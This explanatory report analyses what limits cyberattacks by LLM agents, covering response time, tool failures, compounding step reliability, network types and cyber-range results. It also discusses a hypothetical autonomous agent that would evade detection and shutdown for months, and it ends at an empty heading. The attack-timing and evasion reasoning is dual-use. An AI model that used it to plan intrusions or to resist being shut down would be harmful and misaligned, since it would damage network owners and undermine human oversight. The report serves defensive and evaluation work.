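# What limits cyberattacks by LLM agents: response time, connectivity, tools and detection across networks

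## How an LLM agent attacks a network, and what can slow or stop it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that can only take a piece of text and write a continuation. In an LLM agent, the model chooses an action, a second program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. If the actions are commands to a computer, the agent can do much of what a person at a keyboard can do, including breaking into other computers. Security firms break into computers with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, which is called penetration testing, while criminals and intelligence services do so without permission.

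An LLM agent attacking a network is limited by how quickly its model responds, whether it can stay connected to both the model and the target, whether its tools work, and whether the people and software guarding the network catch it before it finishes. To judge how much each limit matters, we need to know whether it delays the attacker by, say, an hour or removes the attacker from the network, and make a rough calculation in either case.

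### The agent's loop

The usual design for an LLM agent is called ReAct, from "reason" and "act". *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, describes a model that reasons in writing about what to do, requests a tool, waits for the result, and resumes reasoning with that result in view. A tool can be any program, such as a network scanner, a web browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and it runs the actions, so the model never interacts with the target directly.

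*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested four models with a simple scaffold. Each model made 100 attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and study attackers, which offered three deliberately weak services. On every turn the model returned some reasoning, one command and its own label for the stage of the attack. The scaffold ran the command, with a limit of 300 seconds, and sent back the output. A run ended when the model declared the work complete or after 25 turns. Three of the models were hosted, meaning that they ran on a provider's servers and answered over the internet. For these, the scaffold kept only the opening instructions and the ten most recent messages, about five exchanges, so by turn 20 the model's input no longer included the results from turn 5. The fourth was a local model, running on hardware that its user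 controls, and for this one the scaffold kept the whole conversation.

Other scaffolds divide the work further. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with an orchestrator that plans, an executor that runs the commands, and a validator that compares the evidence with the goal of the current step and lets the run continue, try again or halt. The validator is also a language model and can be wrong. In some runs it took the creation of a file as proof that a step had worked. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacking agents, breaks the agent down into a model, perception, memory, planning and action. In all of these designs, every action requires a pass through the loop, which takes time and can go wrong.

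### From foothold to goal

Security specialists commonly describe an intrusion as a chain. The best-known version comes from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use it to sort what Google DeepMind's tests of its models cover. It has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target;
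2. weaponization, the preparation of the hostile code;
3. delivery of that code;
4. exploitation of a flaw, so that the code runs;
5. installation, which makes the access last;
6. command and control, a channel through which the attacker directs the captured machine;
7. actions on objectives, meaning the theft or damage for which the attacker came.

A second scheme, MITRE ATT&CK, catalogues observed attacker behaviour. It lists tactics (an attacker's immediate goals, such as initial access) and, under each tactic, the techniques attackers have used to achieve it.

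A simple model is often enough to describe an agent's attack inside a network. The agent first gains a foothold, which is the first machine or account it controls. It then looks around, acquires further rights, and moves to another machine or account (lateral movement). The new machine can reach things the old one could not, so the agent looks around again and repeats these steps until it reaches its target.

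An intruder cannot always cross a network just because it has vulnerable machines, since each step of the attack has to make the next one possible. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks and defences, out of products with publicly known flaws. Each network had three layers, with one vulnerable machine in each. They distinguish two ways that attacks that work individually can fail as a chain. One step may give the wrong kind of access, such as permission to read files when the next step needs permission to run commands. Or the access may be sufficient, but a network rule blocks a return connection or the captured machine lacks a program that the next step requires. When they combined flaws at random, an attack could get from end to end in 4% of the networks. Matching the access that each step gave to what the next one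 needed raised this to 43.5%, and also checking the known practical conditions raised it to 60%.

### Slowing an attack and ending it

A constraint slows an attack if the agent can later continue with what it already had, but stops it if the constraint removes something the agent needs and cannot get back, such as its only foothold or the last open route.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an attack that a defender may have slowed but did not stop. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of 13 machines. In two sessions without a defender, it worked for about five hours and about four. When a second agent on the same model defended the network, the attack took a little over twelve hours but still succeeded. With a weaker model defending, it took 4 hours 45 minutes, no longer than without a defender. These are single sessions, and the two undefended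 ones differed by almost an hour, so only the twelve-hour result stands out, and even that could be luck. Delay still helps a defender, because the chance of detection grows with the time an intruder spends inside.

The same obstacle can slow an agent or stop it, depending on the scaffold. During Erdem's runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 91 of 1,135 requests failed because the provider's service was overloaded. A person would have waited a few minutes and tried again. The scaffold waited when a provider reported a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time, but it classified overload errors as refusals and soon gave up. Errors of this kind cut short 39 of the 100 runs, most of them before the agent had broken into anything.

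Deadlines have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of machines an agent could see from about 7 to about 50 without changing the route to the goal. The time per run rose by 71–84% across four models, while success fell by only about ten percentage points. The extra machines seem mainly to have slowed the attacks, and some of the drop in success may come from attacks that ran out of time. Each run was limited to one hour, and in the largest networks two of the four models had typical times at or slightly above that limit.

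Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage of the attack that presents the attacker with significant hurdles. Lohrasbi and colleagues define it as whatever persistently holds up progress, and they exclude a command that fails once unless the cause persists or blocks a later step. Both definitions are based on difficulty, but removing a hard obstacle may only expose the next one. A stricter definition is more useful for comparing limits, in which the bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would most increase an attack's speed or its chance of success.

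The *RangeFactory* experiments illustrate the stricter definition. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, crossed all three layers in 15.4% of runs when it knew only the entry address and the goal. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%. When the agent also learned which services to attack, which known flaws they had and which passwords it needed, it succeeded in 55.7% of runs. Shrinking the network from 50 visible machines to 7 raised its success rate by only about ten percentage points. Among the factors tested, missing knowledge of the weak spots was therefore the bottleneck. The flaws were public, so the model may have seen them in training, and unpublished flaws could give a different result. What limits an attack's speed may also differ from what limits its success, since a slow tool can delay an attack that fails for another reason.

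### How long an attack takes

A simple model of time adds up the steps. If step *i* takes *a* attempts, and each attempt needs model time *m*, tool time *t* and network waiting *w*, then

T = Σ aᵢ × (mᵢ + tᵢ + wᵢ)

Network waiting here means time lost on a slow or broken connection to the target or the model's provider. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives formulas for the first two parts, model time and tool time. Model time is the delay before the first token (a word or piece of a word) appears, plus the number of tokens in the answer divided by the speed at which the model writes them. Long answers therefore take time even on a fast service. Tool time is each tool's delay multiplied by the number of calls to it.

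An attack on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps. As a hypothetical example, if each step took 2.5 attempts on average, and each attempt took 12 seconds of model time, 15 seconds of tool time and 3 seconds of waiting, the attack would take 80 attempts of 30 seconds each, or 40 minutes. The model would account for 40% of that time.

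How much would a faster model help? Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl published in 1967, answers this for any process of which only a part can be speeded up. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) states it for work spread over several processors, but the formula is the same for any source of speed. If a part that takes up the fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by

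S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *p* at 0.4, a model twice as fast speeds the attack up by a factor of 1.25, and a model ten times as fast by a factor of 1.56. An infinitely fast model removes the term p/s and leaves 1/0.6, or 1.67. In the example, this cuts the 40 minutes to 24, the lowest that model speed alone can reach. Halving the number of attempts would cut them to 20, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can save more time than one that answers instantly.

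The 40% is an assumption, and measured shares vary widely. In Erdem's penetration tests, the model took between 4.5% and 31.1% of a typical run, depending on which model was used, so an infinitely fast model would have made the attacks only 1.05 to 1.45 times faster. Much of the remaining time went to one tool for copying databases, which repeatedly hit the 300-second limit. The models were also small or old. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that in agents doing ordinary work, not attacks, the model took 71–98% of the time, so the maximum speedup would be about 3.4 to 50 times. Other measurements of ordinary agents fall nearer the middle. *TomasuLLM* (2026) puts the share of time spent on tools at 35% and 40% on two sets of programming tasks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts it at 13–48%, with up to another 9% for the scaffold's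 own processing. Because the shares differ so much between agents, any estimate of how much a faster model would help depends heavily on the share it uses.

A few slow tool calls can take up most of an attack's time, which an average doesn't show. On a web-browsing benchmark, *SPORK* found that half of all tool calls took less than 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

The sum also assumes that the steps happen one after another. Several agents could work in parallel, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested how much time this saves by applying Amdahl's law with agents in place of processors. Teams finished sooner when the task split into independent pieces, though always by less than the law's maximum, and gained almost nothing when each piece depended on the one before. An intrusion involves both kinds of work. Ten agents can examine ten machines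 at once, but none can enter the inner network until one has taken over the machine that leads there.

### How errors compound

If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. An attack with 32 steps succeeds about 19% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 72% of the time if each is 99% reliable. For an even chance overall, the agent needs about 97.9% on each step. Small changes in reliability therefore make a large difference over a long chain, so a defence that makes each step only slightly less reliable can greatly reduce the attack's chance of success.

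*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents generally have a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. This model fitted test results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long they would take a human, about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time.

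Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026). In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao argues that curves of this sort cannot establish such a decline, because agents fail early on the hard tasks and the easy ones are left. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with length even if it is constant within each task. Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's reanalysis using repeated runs points against a constant or falling rate. In the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained its human times, and in both datasets it rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, so the question is open.

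Failures compound across layers in simulated networks. Jiang and colleagues placed an objective in each of three layers, and Kimi-K3 reached the first in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. After reaching one objective, it reached the next about 87% of the time. The weakest of the four models, GPT-5.6-Luna, got into 44.3% of the networks and through all three layers in 23.5%. Zhao's caution applies here too. The networks in which an agent clears the first layer are probably the ones that suit it, so the 87% may overstate its chance of clearing later layers in other networks.

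What counts as a step also matters. A typical Kimi-K3 run contained 138 tool calls, and many of them probably failed, after which the agent tried something else. If a single failed call had ended a run, the model would have needed to get more than 99.5% of its calls right to finish as often as it did.

An agent's success depends less on how often it fails than on whether it can recover. If each of 32 steps has a 95% chance of working, the agent has a 19% chance of completing them all. Allowing one retry per step, independent of the first attempt and equally likely to work, raises that to 92%. If the retry works only half the time, because whatever caused the first failure is often still there, the chance is 44%. Without retries, a second complete route to the goal, equally long and independent of the first, would raise the chance from 19% to 35%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody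 has measured step-by-step reliability in a real intrusion and real steps are not independent.

Evidence on whether LLM agents recover from their mistakes is mixed, and persisting in them seems to be a trait of some models rather than all. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on ordinary tasks of increasing length, argues that an agent tends to persist in a wrong assumption, so it completes long tasks less often than it would if each part succeeded or failed independently. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, which would imply 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is higher than the roughly 34% that the same calculation predicts.

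An attack's success depends a good deal on how the agent responds to failure. Lohrasbi and colleagues distinguish retrying, which repeats or repairs a plan, from replanning, which changes the strategy. They count rewording a command without changing its false assumption as repetition. They had a panel of language models judge the best run of each agent. In the easier of two scenarios, 5 of 20 judgments found no meaningful adaptation when a human expert had laid out the steps, and all 20 found none when the agent had only the goal. The models running the agents were a generation or more old, and no human checked the verdicts. In one run, an agent that had planned its own steps did drop a failing approach, take another and reach the goal. *RangeFactory* gives a cleaner comparison, based on 77 failed attacks that it attributes to execution rather than the network. Of these, 14 succeeded when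 the agent got another 100 turns, and 31 succeeded when it retried after a second agent had diagnosed what went wrong.

Each retry raises the number of attempts in the sum for time, so when an agent recovers from an error that would have ended its attack, the attack continues but takes longer.

### Five kinds of network

Most of these experiments use imitation office networks that are easy to attack. AISI says that its own ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The same agent would face different conditions on other networks, and three matter most for the limits discussed here: which machines an intruder can reach from its current position, how long messages take, and who is monitoring the network.

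| Network | What it is | Reachability | Delay | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | An organisation's computers, servers and accounts | Often wide from inside, unless segmentation divides the network into parts | Short | Usually the densest: protective software on machines, and often a team that reads the alerts |
| Cloud | Machines and services rented in a provider's data centres | Set mostly by accounts and permissions, less by location | Short | The provider can log most administrative actions, but the customer has to read the logs |
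| Industrial | Operational technology (OT): computers that control physical equipment | Ideally through a few guarded crossings from the office side | Short on modern links, long on old ones, and the equipment moves at its own pace | Often little on the devices, though regular traffic makes oddities easier to see |
| Wireless | Devices joined by radio over short or medium range, such as Wi-Fi, sensors or drones | Open to anyone in radio range, and often to few beyond it | Varies with signal and interference | Patchy, since small devices keep few records |
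| Mobile | Phones and other devices on an operator's cellular network | Devices are seldom directly reachable from the internet | Varies as devices move and change base station | Mostly in the operator's hands |

Some networks depart from these tendencies. Xu and colleagues instead divide networks into those with fixed infrastructure, those with mobile infrastructure, and those with none, in which devices pass messages along for one another. Some drone and sensor networks are of this last kind, and they can lose a route when a device flies away.

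The cloud row may be the least intuitive, because an attacker can often "move" through a cloud without reaching a new machine. AISI describes a case in which a model found five steps that, chained together, let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data through a misconfiguration. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

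## Three views of how much practical limits matter

Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI had built, in every run that finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). People who accept that result can disagree about what it means for real networks. One view is that success in a test network doesn't carry over to real ones, which have defenders and are much less tidy. Another is that LLM agents are overcoming their limits so fast that any list of those limits will soon be out of date. A third is that the outcome now depends on what the defender has left exposed and how quickly the defender reacts, rather than on the attacker's skill.

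People often defend more than one of these positions. AISI gives arguments for the first two. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, makes the fullest case for the third, though he accepts some points from both of the others.

### Success in a test network

The first view starts from what a cyber range leaves out. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, no penalties for triggering alerts and no defensive software. Zero Energy added endpoint protection, which detects and blocks malicious activity on a machine, but it still had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network's alerts and responds to attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that it had no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the clutter that builds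 up in a working company. The goal was also narrow, since the agent only had to recover one administrator's credential and didn't have to steal anything or keep its access afterwards.

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on the further barriers an attacker would face outside the laboratory. Companies put safeguards on their strongest models and monitor how customers use them. The attacker would also have to gain initial access to the target, then avoid or outpace any team guarding it.

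These chances multiply, just as the chances of completing each step of an attack do. Suppose an agent always succeeds inside a range, but a real attacker has an even chance of getting the model to cooperate, an even chance of getting in, and an even chance of finishing before a defender intervenes. If these are independent, the attack succeeds one time in eight. The even chances are invented, but an agent with perfect results in a range could similarly fail often outside it. Mathur himself doubts that the barriers would currently do much to stop an attack.

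*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study of AI in government cyber defence by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the NCSC, argues that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of the real world. This warning applies to defence as well as attack. A model that detects intruders in a synthetic test might miss them in a real network, which would help the attacker.

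An older version of the first view held that AI systems would lack the knowledge needed for targeted attacks. In 2025 Dan Schiappa, an executive at the security company Arctic Wolf, argued in Cyber Defense Magazine's *The Limitations of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* that to attack an organisation precisely, an AI system would need intimate knowledge of its unique mix of tools, settings and security controls. He thought attackers would struggle to provide that knowledge, and expected most AI-driven attacks to remain broad and untargeted for the time being. He also thought defenders were far from having a fully automated security operations centre (SOC), because poor training data could overwhelm it with false alarms.

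Schiappa was describing the models of 2025, and his argument is somewhat weaker now. Models found their own route through Zero Energy, where AISI had planted none, so an agent can apparently learn some of what it needs during an attack. But knowledge still matters, as it did for Kimi-K3 in the *RangeFactory* experiments.

The untidiness of a real network could confuse an agent or break a chain of steps that would work in a cleaner network. But it also includes old software, forgotten machines and weak passwords, which give an attacker more ways in. Infosecurity Magazine reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. The lack of defenders is therefore a better reason to doubt range results than the lack of mess, though it is a weaker reason for the many organisations that have no one watching their alerts.

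The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These show that AI is useful to attackers outside test ranges too. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a drafted email to a complete intrusion, so the attacks don't establish whether an agent could have carried them out alone.

### The limits are giving way

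In 2025, Xu and colleagues set out an economic version of the second view, which they call Cyber Threat Inflation. They define it as a drastic fall in the cost of launching cyberattacks and a significant rise in how far attackers can scale them.

Xu and colleagues start from the labour that attacks require. Some attacks used to take months and need scarce experts. If agents reduce the time, expertise and resources needed at every stage, the same work takes hours, and people with little skill can have agents do it. They then describe three ways the scale of attacks grows. Agents automate tasks that only skilled specialists could do before (capability uplift), and they can work continuously and in parallel (throughput uplift). Agents that can reason may also adapt to a defence while attacking it (autonomous risk emergence).

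Xu and colleagues argue that most organisations can no longer expect to avoid sophisticated attacks. Such attacks used to come mainly from well-funded groups, but in their account individuals and small groups can now attempt them at any hour. They add that many defenders still plan for human attackers, and they conclude that existing defences are inadequate.

Their evidence is uneven. To show that agents are capable, they cite RapidPen, an agent that gained command-line access to a machine in 200–400 seconds, at an estimated 30 to 60 cents per run, and succeeded 60% of the time. To show that agents can adapt, they cite a system that reads satellite data and detects anomalies. Detecting anomalies is normally a defender's job, so this is weak evidence that attacking agents adapt. They also list weaknesses that defenders could exploit, including limited memory and a tendency to make things up,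 but these may be less severe in newer models.

The part about cost is stronger, because it partly answers the first view. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of one success is *c/p*. With RapidPen's figures of 60 cents and 60%, that is one dollar. If real defences cut the success rate to 1%, it rises to $60, which is still very little. An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation they break into can therefore tolerate a high rate of failure. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt loses the attacker only the price of the run. If each failure may also alert the defender or lose the attacker an account, the attacker can't simply buy more attempts. RapidPen's figures are also for access to a single machine, and crossing a whole network would cost more.

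In December 2026, AISI called its findings a conservative estimate of the models' capability that "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. A model that completes an attack in a test can do so under those conditions, and Help Net Security lists changes that might improve the result, including better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent. AISI also saw the models carry out original security research for the first time in its ranges, and took this as a sign that they could do more than it had measured.

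The result is a lower bound on what the models can do in a range like Zero Energy. Some conditions in the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models may therefore be more capable than the test showed and still fail against a network with a good SOC, so the first two views are compatible on this point.

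AISI also misjudged how long its own test would last. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. If professional evaluators can be this wrong, we should be wary of anyone's confidence that a particular limit will last. Still, this was one forecast about one range, and forecasters can also overestimate progress.

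The longer trend points the same way. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and AISI said the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by 5.3. AISI says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow, but a few months of very fast progress are only weak evidence that it will continue.

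Trends in task length measure skill, but some limits on agents have little to do with skill. A more capable model still faces the same provider rate limits and the same rules blocking traffic between parts of a network. It can get more out of each request or find a route the rules don't cover, so skill may weaken these limits indirectly. The size of that effect has to be assessed separately for each limit and can't be inferred from a single doubling time.

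Limits that depend on the provider may also weaken as similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The NCSC expects open-weight models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI has found that they are four to six months behind the strongest models. The forecast is plausible but uncertain, since AISI cautioned in July 2026 that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

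### Exposure and speed of response

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day as AISI's results. He argues that organisations can't control how capable attackers become, but can reduce the opportunities available to a capable attacker, human or AI-assisted. He advises them to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws "within hours, not days", watch continuously for signs of intrusion, and be ready to isolate and recover affected machines. He also advises replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but says it has become more urgent.

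The number of services a company exposes to the internet matters more when attackers can search for weaknesses with little effort. If a company exposes 100 services, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a weakness that would let an attacker in, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 services it is about 18%. People searching by hand might never have tried the weak service, but agents can check them all, so the company can no longer count on attackers missing it.

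Speed of response can be put in similar terms. Let *T* be the time an intruder needs to reach its goal, *D* the time the defender takes to notice the intrusion, and *R* the time from noticing it to shutting the intruder out. Leaving other obstacles aside, the intruder succeeds if

T < D + R

The first two views differ mainly on *T* and on whether the agent can finish at all. Haigh's advice is about *D* and *R*, which the defender can change, and about the openings that let an attack start.

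In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames gaps in security on years of technical debt, meaning maintenance and replacement that organisations have put off, and on a failure to put basic protections in place. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* uses the phrase "tech on the cheap" for the same thing. The NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in remote services. Tom Lovell, who heads security services at Infinity Group, says that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can search for such openings.

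Some recent attacks fit this description. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the NCSC had recorded several incidents since September in which autonomous tools made for penetration testing led to intrusions and disrupted organisations' work. The attackers relied on simple weaknesses such as guessable passwords, and the NCSC said they were not using new flaws or known flaws that the victims had failed to patch. Faster patching would not have prevented these attacks, but exposing fewer services and strengthening logins might have. Haigh's advice therefore covers several problems, and an organisation that solves one can remain open to the others.

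The third view also has weaknesses. Organisations have had most of this advice for years, and many have not followed it. Some can't follow it quickly because old industrial systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern security software. Zero Energy also provides little evidence on whether reducing internet exposure works, since the models began with access to the internal network. It does show that careful configuration may not be enough when nobody is monitoring the network, because AISI designed the range to follow many recommended practices.

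An attacker's skill can still matter when the defender is well prepared. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, concludes that if attackers and defenders had comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage would move to areas where people still add something AI can't, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and the use of insiders. If so, ordinary criminals' skills may matter less than they did, while those of rare specialists could matter more.

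Haigh concedes to the first view that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable SOC. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Haigh concedes to the second view that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. KBY Technologies adds that this applies especially to organisations that fall short of two government-backed security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. Haigh also thinks any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

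These positions are consistent if networks differ enough. An agent might break into a company with a poorly maintained network and no security operations centre, but fail against a bank with a good one. Both results would fit Haigh's view, so it is hard to refute with a single test. A better test would be to compare organisations that face similar attacks but differ in exposure or speed of response, and see which ones the agents get into.

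### What a sustained operation would need

A run in a cyber range ends when the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget, but spies and some criminals may want to stay in a network for months. In 2026 researchers described a future system, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), that would plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would operate at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency.

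Breaking into networks is only half of what such an agent would have to do. The researchers list five further kinds of work needed to keep the operation going:

- setting up and maintaining the computers, network connections and software on which the agent runs;
- coordinating many copies of the agent and their tools, with secure communication and shared knowledge;
- obtaining computing power and money;
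- escaping detection and attempts to shut it down;
- adapting to new defences and improving its own abilities.

In a range, the testers do much of this work. They provide the computers, the model and the budget, and in Zero Energy no defender was trying to shut the agent down. A perfect score is therefore mainly evidence of the ability to break in. Someone who holds the first view can reasonably point out that AISI's result shows much less about the rest of the list.

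Not every attacker needs an agent that can do all five. Human operators could set up the infrastructure or restart the operation after a shutdown, though their involvement makes the attack easier to trace to them. An agent that had escaped its operators' control would have no such help and would have to stay focused on its own aims while people tried to stop it. The researchers therefore think early HACCAs are unlikely to escape control and sustain themselves.

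They offer 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems become feasible. This is a simple extrapolation from doubling times of seven months for software tasks and eight for cyber tasks. It assumes that progress continues and that success on test tasks is a good guide to what a real operation requires. AISI has since reported a faster rate, which would give an earlier date by the same method. However, a faster rate doesn't support the assumption about test tasks, and the tests hardly measure most of the five requirements.

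These requirements also give defenders possible places to intervene, because an operation that lasts for months has to keep paying for computing power and keep its machines in contact. The researchers group countermeasures into delaying the spread of the technology, defending likely targets, detecting operations and disrupting them. They doubt that any single measure would be reliable, and they describe their proposals as unvalidated starting points. They think much depends on whether defenders keep pace, and note that regional utilities and healthcare providers have struggled to adopt even current good practice. This supports Horne's complaint and suggests that the third view's remedy will be hard to carry out.

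### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about six questions.

1. Does the time an agent spends waiting for its model give defenders a useful chance to act? On the second view, this time will shrink as models answer faster and need fewer attempts. On the third, it matters only in comparison with *D* and *R*. An attack that takes five hours is slow for a team that deals with alerts within an hour, and fast for a company that reads Friday's alerts on Monday.

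2. Can the agent keep the connections it needs? AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so the results are little help in judging how often a real attack would fail because the agent lost its link to the provider or the target.

3. Do quotas, blocked accounts and cost put a ceiling on attacks? Cyber Threat Inflation requires failures to be cheap. The first view counts providers' safeguards and monitoring among the barriers to a real attack, but these may not apply to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own hardware.

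4. Do tools and their errors still stop agents? In the older tests, agents often repeated a failing approach. AISI reports that the Astra models built or repaired their own tools when they needed to, which suggests that a broken tool now costs the strongest models time more often than it ends their attacks. Whether weaker and cheaper models can do the same is less clear.

5. Will defenders detect an agent, and remove it before it finishes? The first view relies on this more than on anything else. Haigh thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but a SOC can have the evidence in its logs and still read it too late. Zero Energy had no SOC, so it can't show which would happen.

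6. Is there one answer for every kind of network? Zero Energy imitates an office network that runs entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI itself calls unusual today. Xu and colleagues examine their three classes of network separately, because agents face different obstacles in each. The bottleneck in a cloud service, where an intruder moves between accounts, may be quite different from the one in a factory full of old controllers or in a group of drones that keep losing contact.

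## Does response time hold attacks back?

An agent cannot act while its model is generating a reply. For most of an intrusion, this delay hardly hinders the attacker, because a vulnerable server or a file of passwords will usually still be there a minute later. The delay matters when something in the network changes faster than the agent can respond, or when the defender is about to shut the agent out.

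### Where the time in one turn goes

The earlier example gave each attempt 30 seconds: 12 for the model, 15 for the tool and 3 lost on connections. The model's time has two parts, reading and writing. So does the tool's, since a tool does some work itself and then waits for the target to answer. Leaving the connections aside, the delay of one turn is

d = I/r + O/g + t + v

Here *I* is the number of input tokens the model has to process, *r* is the speed at which it reads them, *O* is the number of tokens it writes, *g* is the speed at which it writes them, *t* is the tool's own working time, and *v* is the time spent waiting for the target.

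A model can process many input tokens at once, but it generates output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. This makes output much slower per token than input. However, the input is usually far longer, because many scaffolds resend the whole conversation on every turn. Providers can cache the results of processing the earlier text so that the model only has to process the new text.

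As an invented example, suppose the model reads 20,000 new tokens at 10,000 a second and writes 600 at 60 a second. Reading takes 2 seconds and writing takes 10. If the tool runs for 5 seconds and the target takes 10 to answer, a model that writes twice as fast saves 5 of the 27 seconds. The wait for the target varies the most. A web server may answer in a tenth of a second, but an agent that needs an administrator to log in may have to wait until the next morning, and a faster model won't shorten that wait.

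The model pauses between actions, but once it has started a tool, the tool runs at its own speed. The tool can react to events in milliseconds if someone has programmed the reaction in advance. A slow model therefore holds an attack back only when the model itself has to make the decision.

### Many agents, one chain

An attacker can run many agents at once. A hundred agents with 30-second turns get through 200 turns a minute between them, which is useful for searching a thousand machines for a weak password. It helps much less when each step needs the result of the one before. If an attack needs *K* turns in total, its longest chain of dependent turns is *L*, and *n* agents share the work, the time is at least

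T ≥ d × max(K/n, L)

An attack of 400 turns takes one agent 3 hours 20 minutes. If the longest chain of turns that must run in sequence is 80, five agents need at least 40 minutes. Fifty agents also need at least 40 minutes, because adding agents doesn't shorten the chain.

Parallel agents can remove some of the repeated attempts within a chain, though. The 80 turns in the example came from 32 steps that took 2.5 attempts each on average, because each attempt had a 40% chance of success. If five agents try each step at the same time, and succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds in the first round 92% of the time, and the attack takes about 17 minutes. The minimum is 16 minutes, because each of the 32 steps still takes 30 seconds. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real saving would probably be smaller. Five simultaneous attempts are also easier to notice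 than one.

Even a large team of agents can take more than a day to solve a hard problem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a trial in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a web browser's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. The model took 29 hours to produce its first working attack on the browser, and the investigators later found that the tested version lacked some of the released product's protections. The trial was research on one program, not an attack on a network, and we would need a similar run with a single agent to know how much time the subagents saved.

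### The task that every agent failed

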